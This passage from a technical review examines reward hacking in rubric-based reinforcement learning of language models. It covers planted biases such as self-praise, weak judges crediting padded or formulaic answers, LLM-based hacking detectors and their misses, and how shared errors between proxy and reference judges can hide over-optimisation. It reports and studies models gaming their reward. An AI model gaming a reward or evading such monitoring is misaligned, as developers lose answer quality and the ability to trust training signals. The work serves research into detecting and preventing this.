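
where a successful response is one with a clean score above 0.5. An odds ratio above 1 means that the feature tends to accompany good answers. It was 0.53 and 0.57 for self-praise, 0.86 for format, 1.02 for tone, and 0.91 and 1.09 for words on HealthBench and VerInstruct respectively. Features with lower odds ratios generally took hold later, with a rank correlation of −0.83 (calculated here). Wang and colleagues argue that training reinforces a feature sooner if good responses already contain it, whereas the model has to move away from good answers to discover a feature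 like self-praise.

This explanation is sensible, but six runs support it only weakly, and the odds ratio depends on the period used. Over the first 30 steps, it was 1.01 for format on VerInstruct and 0.78 for words on HealthBench. That reverses their ranking by odds ratio, although the words took hold 210 steps earlier. The size of the bonus also matters for some features. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 made the words reach 20% on HealthBench at step 80 instead of 139, but format on VerInstruct reached 20% at step 169 instead of 171.

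An odds ratio below 1 usually means that a in the slope formula is negative, because responses with the feature are worse on average. But the slope against the mean turns negative only when a is below −0.25 (half the bonus in size), because the bonus also moves responses to the right. If clean scores were pass or fail, an odds ratio of 0.53 could not bring a below −0.16, whatever the success rate. The slope could then turn negative only with an odds ratio below 0.36. In that case, the early slope would be positive in all six settings, even where the planted feature accompanies worse answers.

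With G on the horizontal axis, the slope becomes

slope against G = 0.5 × p(1 − p) × a / Var(G)

which always has the same sign as a. It would probably be negative at first for the four settings with odds ratios below 1 and positive for the other two. Noise in the reference usually creates a spurious downward slope on this axis, but it cannot do so here because P contains exactly the same G, noise included. CHERRL is therefore an unusually favourable case for Taffé's choice of axis. Even so, the slope still returns to zero once the feature is universal.

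### The clean judge's own mistakes

The proxy and the reference in CHERRL share one clean judge. If that judge overrates a response by 0.3, both P and G rise by 0.3 and their difference does not change. The plot can therefore show the planted bonus but none of the judge's own errors, even though training also rewards the model for exploiting those errors.

The judge's errors affect the horizontal position of each point. Random error increases V, which flattens the slope without changing the vertical scatter. When half the responses have the feature and a = 0, doubling V reduces the slope from 0.40 to 0.22.

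Two members of Wang's team checked the clean judge by using the same rubrics to score responses from 24 training steps. The judge's scores differed from theirs by 0.095 on average. This is about the size of the gap at onset (0.08 to 0.12), although errors in opposite directions would partly cancel when averaged. The check does not show whether the judge's errors grew during training, which matters most for over-optimisation.

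In the run without a bonus, P and G are identical, so every point lies exactly on zero at every checkpoint. Yet after training on HealthBench without a bonus, the model's score on WritingBench, a test of general writing, had fallen from 4.5 to 4.1. Flaws in the judge may have caused this, or the model may have lost some writing ability while training on medical questions, and the plot cannot distinguish these explanations because every difference is zero.

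Real judges can make errors that do serious harm. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with another language model as the judge. At a strict threshold, the judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, when tested on questions it had not trained on, the model refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known. If the same judge had supplied both scores, as in CHERRL, the plot would not have shown those rejections.

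### Reading the logs without a reference

Ordinary training doesn't provide a clean score for every response, so Wang and colleagues also built a detector that works without one. Their Reward Hacking Detection Agent is a language model with tools for searching and analysing training logs. It receives the prompts, responses, rubrics, step numbers and proxy scores, but not G or B. It compares early and late responses, looks for a possible shortcut, measures how often it appears at different steps, and narrows down when it became common.

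The best version estimated the onset to within 16 steps in five of the six hacked runs. Its estimate for the format bias was 82 steps late but still fell within the wide range of possible onsets. Its errors added up to 120 steps, compared with 198 for a general coding agent that used the same language model. A simpler monitor, which read three responses at each of 16 fixed steps, failed to detect hacking in three of the six runs.

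Comparing several points in training seems essential. In one run with a different language model, the agent looked mainly at the first and last steps. It correctly recognised the hacking but put the onset at step 631, when the shortcut was fully established, instead of step 116, when it emerged.

These results probably make the agent look better than it is. It had the logs of the whole run, including hundreds of steps after some of the onsets, so the test does not show how early it could raise an alarm during training. Wang and colleagues tested it on the six runs with hacking but not the two without, so its false alarm rate is unknown. All the planted features are visible in the text, whereas a judge that rewards plausible factual errors might leave no obvious pattern.

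It is possible to find the right step and still misidentify the fault. One version dated self-praise on HealthBench to step 459, one step before the onset, but described it as a formatting template, so a developer who acted on that description would have corrected the wrong thing.

*BenchShield* (2026) reports a much less favourable result for a model that reads records without seeing how they were scored. The model classified 40 records of AI agents at work as reward hacking or legitimate, and was right only 36.4% of the time, worse than guessing. It missed 65% of the hacking and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the legitimate work. The tasks and the available evidence both differ. The model had to judge each record separately, whereas Wang's agent could compare responses from before and after a habit spread.

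## Medical and science answers graded by stronger judges

In CHERRL, one model supplied both scores, so subtracting G from P cancelled that model's mistakes. Two 2026 studies from Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, used a cheaper model to give the rewards and stronger models to regrade the same answers. The researchers planted no fault in the cheaper model, so any weakness the chatbot exploited was already there.

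### A score made of criteria

Both studies, like CHERRL, score answers against rubrics. Each prompt has its own list of criteria, and the judge marks each one as met or not met. RubricHub, which supplied the rubrics for training in both studies, has 16 criteria for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One criterion asks for the range of 1 to 4 years, another for a brief answer, and another for the exact phrase "ligament laxity". The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

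R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k and sₖ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the first and third scores 0.7.

The proxy and the reference apply the same criteria with the same weights, so their scores already share a unit and a zero. The difference for a single answer is also easy to interpret:

P − G = share credited only by the proxy − share credited only by the reference

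A 40-point gap therefore means that, on balance, the proxy gives credit for 40% of the rubric's weight where the reference gives none.

### The reference peaks at step 240

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, using GRPO and rewards from GPT-4o-mini. Every 20 steps, the model's answers to prompts it had not trained on were graded by both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much. The medical run used the 1,000 prompts of HealthBench-Hard, whose criteria physicians wrote. The science run used 368 prompts from ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions.

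In the medical run, both scores rose at first. The reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. In the science run, the reference score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and had fallen to about 46% by step 600.

The next table converts the published scores into positions on the difference-against-mean plot. Yang and colleagues do not state the proxy score at either peak. The third row assumes that the highest proxy score and the widest gap came at the same checkpoint.

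| Run | Steps | P | G | Difference | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | About 240 (peak of G) | Not stated | 31.2 | – | – |
| Medical | Average of 400–600 | 68.5 | 28.2 | 40.3 | 48.4 |
| Medical | Widest gap | 72 | 28 | 44 | 50 |
| Science | About 200 (peak of G) | Not stated | 67.5 | – | – |
| Science | Average of 400–600 | 87.6 | 50.4 | 37.2 | 69.0 |

The proxy scores at the reference's peak are missing, but the medical path is steeper than 2, the threshold for over-optimisation, for any peak proxy score below 68.5%. The medical reference lost 3.0 points between its peak and the later average. The path slope is 4.2 if the proxy score at the peak was 60%, 10 if it was 64%, and −22 if it was 66%. In science, the reference lost 17.1 points, and a proxy score of 80% at the peak would give a slope of −5.2.

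The science run also shows a difficulty with scores that have a maximum. A proxy score of 87.6% has little room to rise. If the proxy stops rising while the reference keeps falling, the path slope is exactly −2. A small random dip in the proxy would then make both scores look as if they were simply getting worse.

The evidence for a fall is much stronger in science than in medicine. The medical peak is the highest of about 30 evaluations, so it probably includes some luck. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington et al., 2026) reports 95% confidence intervals of about ±2 points for scores on 1,000 HealthBench prompts. Grading the same prompts at every checkpoint removes some of this uncertainty, but the 3.0-point fall in medicine is still modest. Chance could hardly explain the 17-point fall in science. The reference also fell in smaller models, by 4.7 points in medicine and 21.6 in science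 with 4 billion parameters, and by 3.5 and 15.9 points with 1.7 billion.

After training, the smaller models had high proxy scores but low reference scores. In medicine, the late proxy scores of the three models were all between 66% and 70%, but their reference scores ranged from 16.3% for the smallest to 28.2% for the largest. A line on the plot from the smallest model to the largest would have a slope of −1.4 (calculated here). A single model's path during over-optimisation can be much steeper, so putting several models on one plot would mix differences between models with changes within each model.

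### When a biased reference can bend the curve

Claude Sonnet 4.6 also makes mistakes, so the falling scores it gives might not mean that the answers got worse. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias can't explain the fall. A judge that is always 10 points too strict lowers the whole reference curve by 10 points but doesn't change its shape. For the same reason, they don't interpret the size of the gap and look only at whether the two curves diverge.

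Their argument extends to a slightly more realistic judge. Suppose that a judge wrongly credits a share f of unmet criteria and wrongly rejects a share h of met ones. If T is the share truly met, the expected score is

f + (1 − f − h)T

This score rises and falls with T as long as f and h add up to less than 1. The scores from two judges with different but constant error rates would therefore change direction at the same time, although the gap between them could widen or narrow. One score can rise while the other falls only if at least one judge's error rate changes during training.

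Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the errors that change might be the reference's. For example, if Claude Sonnet marks formulaic answers too harshly, the scores it gives would fall as the model learned to write them, even if their content was just as good.

They give two reasons to blame the proxy instead. The first comes from a count of criteria at step 600, excluding those with negative weights. In medicine, GPT-4o-mini accepted 87.7% of these criteria as met and Claude Sonnet accepted 48.7%. GPT-4o-mini accepted about 81% of the criteria that Claude Sonnet rejected, and rejected only about 5% of those that Claude Sonnet accepted (both calculated here). The disagreement was therefore one-sided, but these figures don't show which judge was right.

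The second reason is more independent because it comes from the answers themselves. Late in training, they were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit. A reader would probably agree that these answers were worse.

A deletion test provides further evidence against the cheap judge. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a particular criterion and used GPT-5.5 to remove the content it required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When the edit removed only generic statements, the judges kept 93.1% and 95.0% of the credits, respectively. Some edits may have left part of the required content behind, but both judges clearly gave a lot of credit for content that had been removed.

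Fan and Yoon found the same divergence in training. When they trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench with each of these judges, the training reward rose while the score from a panel of three stronger models fell. The panel used a different grading prompt from the training judge, so the size of the gap between the two scores depends on the prompts as well as the models.

### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues tried to reduce over-optimisation by ignoring a random subset of each rubric's criteria at every training step. They scored all 16 answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stayed comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion adds nothing to the score on steps that leave that criterion out. The table shows averages over steps 400 to 600 for the 8-billion-parameter model.

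| Criteria dropped | Medical G | Medical gap | Science G | Science gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 40.3 | 50.4 | 37.2 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 38.7 | 56.8 | 29.9 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 38.4 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but did not prevent it. With half the criteria dropped, the science reference score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Rubrics often contain several versions of the same requirement, so Yang and colleagues also tried dropping similar criteria together. This raised the reference score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

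The medical gains may be partly luck. Yang and colleagues ran most settings once but trained the 4-billion-parameter medical model twice with half the criteria dropped. The reference averaged 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in the other, compared with 23.2% when no criteria were dropped. The two runs differ by more than the whole medical gain in the table. The science gains of six to seven points at 8 billion parameters are more convincing.

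These experiments also show that a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean better answers. A competing method, POW3R, gives more weight to criteria on which the sampled answers differ. It had the lowest medical reference score, 27.0%, but its gap of 40.2 points was about the same as with no intervention. Dropping 40% of the criteria raised the reference score slightly, to 28.5%, but widened the gap to 41.3 points.

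### Which new credits are wrong?

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared a weak training judge with a strong one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts, with either GPT-4o-mini or the larger GPT-OSS-120B giving the reward. Their reference was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in each domain.

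At each checkpoint, they find the criteria that the training judge credits now but did not credit 25 steps earlier. They define the exploitation rate as the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members reject.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

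With the weak judge, most new credits were eventually wrong by the panel's standard. The medical rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the rise was not limited to a small model. However, the rate can rise even if the judge gets no worse, because correct new credits become rarer when a model stops making real progress, and mistakes then make up a larger share of the total.

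The exploitation rate has a simple relation to the path slope. Suppose that the panel never splits and that answers never lose a credit they already had. If a share e of new credits is wrong, the reference rises by (1 − e) for every point the proxy gains, so

path slope = 2e / (2 − e)

An exploitation rate of 39% gives a slope of 0.48, and a rate of 65% gives 0.96. Even if every new credit were wrong, the slope would only reach 2, because the reference score would stay flat. The reference score falls only when answers also stop meeting criteria they used to meet, which the exploitation rate doesn't count.

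In the weak medical run, the panel's score rose from 24.6% to 37.9% by step 250, then fell slightly to 36.0% at step 450. In science, it rose from 30.2% to 35.7% and then stayed between 34% and 36%. If the proxy score rose while the reference score stayed flat, the path slope would stay close to 2, and random error would determine which side of the threshold each checkpoint fell on.

HealthBench gave similar results for the medical runs. Mahmoud and colleagues used a fixed set of 1,000 prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. When the weak judge was used for training, the score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain (calculated from the published scores; the paper's text gives a quarter). With the strong judge, the score reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still 31.6% at step 450. The weak judge's reversal is small, but it appeared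 under a different grader and different criteria at about the same point in training as the reversal in the panel's scores.

### The cost of unanimity

The reference panel credits a criterion only if all three members accept it, so G is lower and the gap is larger than they would be under a majority vote.

Mahmoud and colleagues report how often each member rejected a criterion that the other two supported, using answers from the untrained model. These rates add up to 5.7% of medical criteria and 5.2% of science criteria. A training judge that matched the majority perfectly would therefore still show a gap of five or six points. The estimate is this report's own rough calculation and ignores weights.

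If split votes were equally common at every checkpoint, requiring unanimity would add a constant bias and leave the path slope unchanged. But longer and vaguer answers may well produce more split votes. The unanimous score could then fall while the majority score stayed level, so the appearance of over-optimisation would depend on the voting rule. Reporting both scores at every checkpoint would show whether this happened.

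The exploitation rate applies unanimity the other way, counting a credit as wrong only if all three members reject it. It therefore gives a conservative estimate of the training judge's errors, while the gap gives a high one.

### A warning from the model's own probabilities

Three frontier models are expensive to run at every checkpoint, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a signal that needs no outside judge. They give the trained model the rubric and sample ten answers to each prompt. They then measure how probable the same model finds each answer with the rubric in view and without it. The self-internalization gap is

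Δ = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

This gap is normally negative, because the model could see the rubric when it wrote these answers. It approaches zero as the model learns to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. The size of the gap is an estimate of the KL divergence per token between the two ways of answering.

In all four runs, Δ closely followed the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. Two curves that both rise and level off can easily correlate this strongly, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. Δ peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in every run, whereas the training judge's score peaked at or near the end. In the medical runs with the weak judge and models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, stopping at the peak of Δ lost at most 0.13% in panel score. Stopping at the peak of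 the training judge's score lost 0.45% to 1.81%, so even ignoring the warning would have reduced the panel score only slightly here.

Mahmoud and colleagues checked that Δ did not improve merely because the answers written with the rubric got worse. The panel gave those answers steady scores throughout training, averaging 81% in medicine and 67% in science. But Δ measures only how well the model has learned the rubric. If the rubric has the wrong criteria, a model that learns it perfectly will still have a Δ close to zero.

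### Close agreement on answers that may be worse

With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the proxy and panel scores rose together. The path on the difference-against-mean plot would have been nearly flat, perhaps with a constant offset caused by the unanimity rule. A researcher relying on the plot would have concluded that training had gone well.

Mahmoud and colleagues then had the panel's three models compare the final medical model with the untrained one on 500 prompts, both with and without the rubric. On 432 prompts, a majority vote gave a clear winner in both conditions. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 373 of these (86%). Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 355 (82%). On 304 prompts, the judges reversed their verdict when they no longer saw the rubric. The paper's text gives slightly lower percentages, 85.8% and 78.4%.

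The judges also rated several qualities from 1 to 7 without the rubric. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

A little algebra shows why the plot misses this. Let S be the score that a perfect judge would give using the rubric. Then P = S + e₁ and G = S + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are the two judges' errors, and

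P − G = e₁ − e₂

The rubric score S has dropped out, along with any difference between S and true quality. So the plot can show when a judge misapplies the rubric, but not when the rubric itself has the wrong criteria.

Mahmoud and colleagues think these rubrics reward the wrong things. About 90% of the weight is for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% is for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria satisfied from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The researchers present this as a correlation and have not tested whether rebalancing the weights would help.

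*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) offers a different explanation for a similar result. After training on medical rubrics, a model's HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The same judge gave both scores, so the disagreement came from the criteria. The paper attributes the fall to adding up criteria, which lets a model make up for a missed emergency referral with several easy extras. Shortening the answers by 42% did not change the score on the physician criteria. Rewarding related criteria only when they were met together, without changing their wording, recovered about a third of the loss. Either explanation would leave the plot flat, since P and G add up the same criteria.

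The plot was of some help in comparing the runs. By the rubric-free ratings, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak training judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The proxy and panel diverged in the weak-judge runs, which had the larger losses, so a large gap was a reason to worry. Quality also fell in the strong-judge runs, so a small gap was not enough to rule out a problem.

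The panel may also have added little in the strong-judge runs, because the strong training judge agreed with experts about as closely as the panel models meant to check it. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each judge with medical and science experts who had marked the same criteria. On a measure where 100 is perfect agreement, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and the strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored about 80. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

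### How far to trust judges without a rubric

The rubric-free judges do not measure true quality either. Mahmoud and colleagues asked them to rate conciseness, to look especially hard for false claims, and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer one with several errors. A model whose answers had nearly tripled in length was therefore likely to do worse.

Other instructions could give a different result, because judges often prefer long answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had language models evaluate medical answers and found that, on one set of questions, doubling an answer's length was associated with a 1.31-place improvement in its rank. HealthBench scores can also depend on length. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) adjusts the scores for length, which changed how KMed-31B ranked against two competitors on HealthBench Hard. Some of the HealthBench gain in the strong-judge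 run may therefore have come from longer answers.

A limit on answer length can change whether training appears to have helped. Liu and colleagues trained a model using GPT-OSS-120B to give each answer one overall rating based on the rubric. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, the trained model scored 0.322 on HealthBench and the untrained model scored 0.257. On a subset of 1,000 prompts with a limit of 1,024 tokens, the trained model scored 0.208 and the untrained model scored 0.266. In that test, 97% of the trained model's answers reached the limit.

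The results also depend on the choice of prompts. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their comparison on HealthBench, the rubric-free judges preferred the untrained model on only 57% of the prompts with a clear winner, and overall quality fell by 0.24 points. HealthBench gives more weight to avoiding errors than the training rubrics do, but that doesn't explain why judges who never saw the rubric were so much less critical. Shorter answers on these prompts may be part of the reason.

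Rubric-free judges can also contradict one another. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two of them compared models before and after rubric training. In medicine, they preferred the untrained model in 65.7% and 93.6% of pairs. In writing, both almost always preferred the trained model. In science, one preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of pairs and the other in 90.3%, so the conclusion would depend on which judge a researcher used.

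Some studies find that rubric training helps even by standards other than the rubric. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), two judges that had a correct answer but no rubric rated the results of rubric training slightly higher, for example 0.755 against 0.743. But the training changed how a model rewrote search queries, so the model had no direct way to pad its answers.

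A human annotator also preferred a trained model's answers in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The annotator compared 100 pairs of science answers without knowing which model had written which, and preferred the rubric-trained model in 72 pairs and the untrained one in 6. However, the annotator could see the titles of the rubric's criteria, and the untrained model was a base model without instruction tuning. Mahmoud's team started from an instruction-tuned model, which left less for rubric training to improve.

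Mahmoud's rubric-free judges are the same three models as the panel. Removing the rubric was the only change to the judges, so it clearly caused the reversal. But the rubric-free verdict is no more independent than the panel's. If the three models tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement that the untrained model is better is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent judges.

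## When the proxy and the reference make the same mistakes

A more trusted judge is useful as a reference only if it does not make the same mistakes as the proxy. Two language models may well share weaknesses. If both score confident-sounding answers higher, training can make answers sound more confident without making them more correct, and both scores will rise. Figures below without a named source are this report's own calculations.

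### What the subtraction cancels

Write the two scores as

P = T + S + e

G = T + kS + u

S is an error that the proxy makes, such as the credit for a confident tone, and k is the fraction of it that the reference makes too. The remaining errors, e and u, are independent noise for now. Subtracting gives

P − G = (1 − k)S + e − u

True quality cancels, and so does the shared part of the error.

Suppose training leaves T unchanged and raises the average S by 2, with k = 0.7. The proxy score rises by 2 and the reference score by 1.4, so the gap grows by only 0.6. A developer would see the reference score rise and conclude that the answers had improved. The path slope, introduced with the 2022 experiments, is 0.35, far below the threshold of 2 and even below the 0.67 of the normal model, in which quality did improve.

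The scatter of the differences shows even less of S than the gap does. If S varies between responses, it adds only (1 − k)²Var(S) to the variance of the differences, which is 9% of Var(S) at k = 0.7. The slope against the mean is less affected, because it depends on (1 − k²)Var(S) when S is unrelated to quality. With variances of 1 for T and S and 0.5 for each noise term, the slope is 0.33 at k = 0, 0.13 at k = 0.7 and zero at k = 1.

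When k = 1, the difference is e − u, regardless of S. If S rises by 2 on every response, all the points move two units to the right and the plot keeps the same shape.

### How far quality has to fall

The change in the average reference score is

ΔG = ΔT + kΔS

so the reference falls only if true quality drops by more than kΔS. The proxy keeps rising as long as the drop is smaller than ΔS. With ΔS = 2 and k = 0.7, any loss of quality between 0 and 2 is over-optimisation, but the reference falls only when the loss exceeds 1.4. The fraction k is therefore also the fraction of this range in which the reference gives no warning.

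In the first four rows of the table, S rises by 2. In the last row, S does not change and the reference makes a mistake of its own.

| Case | True quality | P | G | Gap | Path slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.7, quality unchanged | 0 | +2.0 | +1.4 | +0.6 | 0.35 |
| k = 0.7, moderate loss | −1.0 | +1.0 | +0.4 | +0.6 | 0.86 |
| k = 0.7, larger loss | −1.6 | +0.4 | −0.2 | +0.6 | 6.00 |
| k = 1, moderate loss | −1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | 0 | 0 |
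| Reference misjudges a new style | +1.0 | +1.0 | −0.5 | +1.5 | 6.00 |

The gap is 0.6 in each of the first three rows, although quality is unchanged in one and falls by 1.6 in another.

Shared error also delays the peak of the reference curve. The invented curves used earlier had P = d. If d(0.8 − 0.2d) is now true quality, it peaks at d = 2, which takes about 147 samples with best-of-n. A reference with k = 0.3 peaks at d = 3.1, which takes about 34,000 samples. With k = 0.7 the peak is at d = 7.8, which would take more samples than anyone could draw. A developer who waited for the reference to peak would stop far too late with k = 0.3 and would never stop with k = 0.7.

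### A false alarm

The reference can also be wrong where the proxy is right. Suppose a model learns a terser style that is truly one point better. The proxy score rises by one point, but the reference is biased towards long answers and scores the new style 1.5 points too low, so the reference score falls by half a point (last row of the table). The path slope is 6, the same as in the third row, where quality fell by 1.6, and the two averages can't show which case has occurred.

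A reference is especially likely to make this mistake when the trained model becomes better at the task than the reference. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key for grading other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same provider or with the same architecture, and underrated models more accurate than itself.

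In an extreme case, a judge knows 80% of the answers and a model gives the same answer as the judge to every question. The model scores 100% by the judge's key, but its true accuracy is 80%. If the model then learns every correct answer, its true accuracy rises to 100% and its score falls to 80%. The effect on chatbot answers is probably milder, because a judge that reads a full explanation may recognise a better answer than it would have given itself.

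Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a related bias in judges that read free-text answers. Nine judges marked answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. Judges favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions (51% against 41%). After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. If the reference is a model, a chatbot's score from it could therefore rise or fall as the chatbot becomes more or less like it.

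### How large is the shared error?

Goel and colleagues measure how similar two models are by comparing their rate of agreement with the rate expected from independent models of the same accuracy. Their measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each option. By this measure, more capable models make more similar mistakes.

Kim and colleagues report the same trend with a simpler measure, which is how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong.

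| Data | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

Models from the same company made the same errors more often, but accurate models made similar errors even when their companies and architectures differed. Comparing this overlap with random choice probably exaggerates the problem, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and even two people who had never met might choose the same one.

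Forecasts give a higher figure that is harder to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" outcome on 568 already resolved questions. The error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77.

But even perfect forecasters would have correlated errors by this definition. If two of them correctly gave an event a 70% chance, both errors would be −0.3 when it happened and +0.7 when it didn't. Human forecasters on the same questions had an average squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.16 to 0.18 for the models. If the human error came entirely from chance in the outcomes, chance alone would produce a correlation of about 0.5 between models whose other errors were independent. The three models also shared a bias, overestimating the probability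 of yes by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

Neither kind of study measures k. The models in them choose among fixed options or predict the future, whereas a judge of quality gives a graded score. Even a correlation between errors in quality scores would not determine k, because the correlation also depends on the noise. If S has a variance of 1, e of 0.5 and u of 0.2, then k = 0.7 gives a correlation of 0.69. With less noise in the reference, k = 0.3 gives the same correlation. The studies also use fixed sets of questions, whereas training selects for the responses that the proxy overrates most. They are good evidence that language models tend to share mistakes, but a developer can't use them to work out how much of a particular reward model's error a particular reference shares.

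Ratings of job applicants come closer to quality scores. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, then subtracted human ratings from the models' ratings. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies correlated at about 0.65. This figure may also be too high. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that independent noise in the reference looks exactly like an error shared by all the judges, because the researcher subtracts the same noisy reference from every score. If the noise in the human ratings had the same variance as each model's own independent error, it would produce a correlation of 0.5 even if the models shared no errors.

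*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) checks whether other judges gave the same verdict when a specialised judge's quality score disagreed with the human label. On a set of essays, the specialised judge wrongly gave the lowest level in 12 cases, and all five judges gave that level in 10 of them. In five errors about the coherence of chatbot responses, all five judges chose the top level when the correct label was one below it. One explanation the paper considers is that the wording of a criterion leads every model to the same answer. If so, giving the proxy and the reference the same rubric could create a shared error even if their training had nothing in common.

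### A judge from another family

Choosing a reference from a different developer is an obvious precaution. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how much it helps with 15 open-weight models from five families, ranging from 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. They compared pairs of models on five datasets of true and false claims, which gave 498 combinations of model pair and dataset. For each pair they measured false agreement, the share of false claims that both models accept:

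false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts and ρ is the correlation between their errors.

Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models using probes, simple classifiers that produce a verdict from a model's internal activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35 and false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered much more than whether the two models came from different families.

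The formula shows why the benefit is small. Suppose two judges each accept 20% of false claims. Both would accept the same 4% of false claims if their errors were independent, 9.8% if the errors had a correlation of 0.36, and 8.2% if the correlation were 0.26. Reducing each judge's error rate to 15% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would lower the overlap to 6.8%. In this example, making the judges more accurate reduces false agreement more than using a judge from another family.

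Using judges from different providers also does little to reduce shared errors when the judges compare two responses. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers and 0.40 between three Gemini models, measured on 400 pairs from RewardBench. Choosing the better of two responses is closer to reward modelling than judging true-or-false claims is, but it still doesn't produce a continuous score.

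### A larger judge

More accurate judges do not necessarily make more independent errors. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the three judges from different providers (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were 91–93% accurate on RewardBench, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Five smaller open-weight judges were only 66% accurate on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.20. Adjusting for how difficult the smaller judges found each pair hardly changed the average error correlation among all six frontier judges.

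The errors of a frontier judge and an open-weight one had a correlation of only 0.07, which is encouraging for developers who use a cheap proxy and an expensive reference. Given the judges' average accuracies, such a proxy would repeat about 43% of the frontier judge's mistakes, compared with 34% if their errors were independent. Checking a strong proxy against an equally strong reference would give much less protection, which may partly explain why the strong training judge and the panel agreed so closely in the medical experiments.

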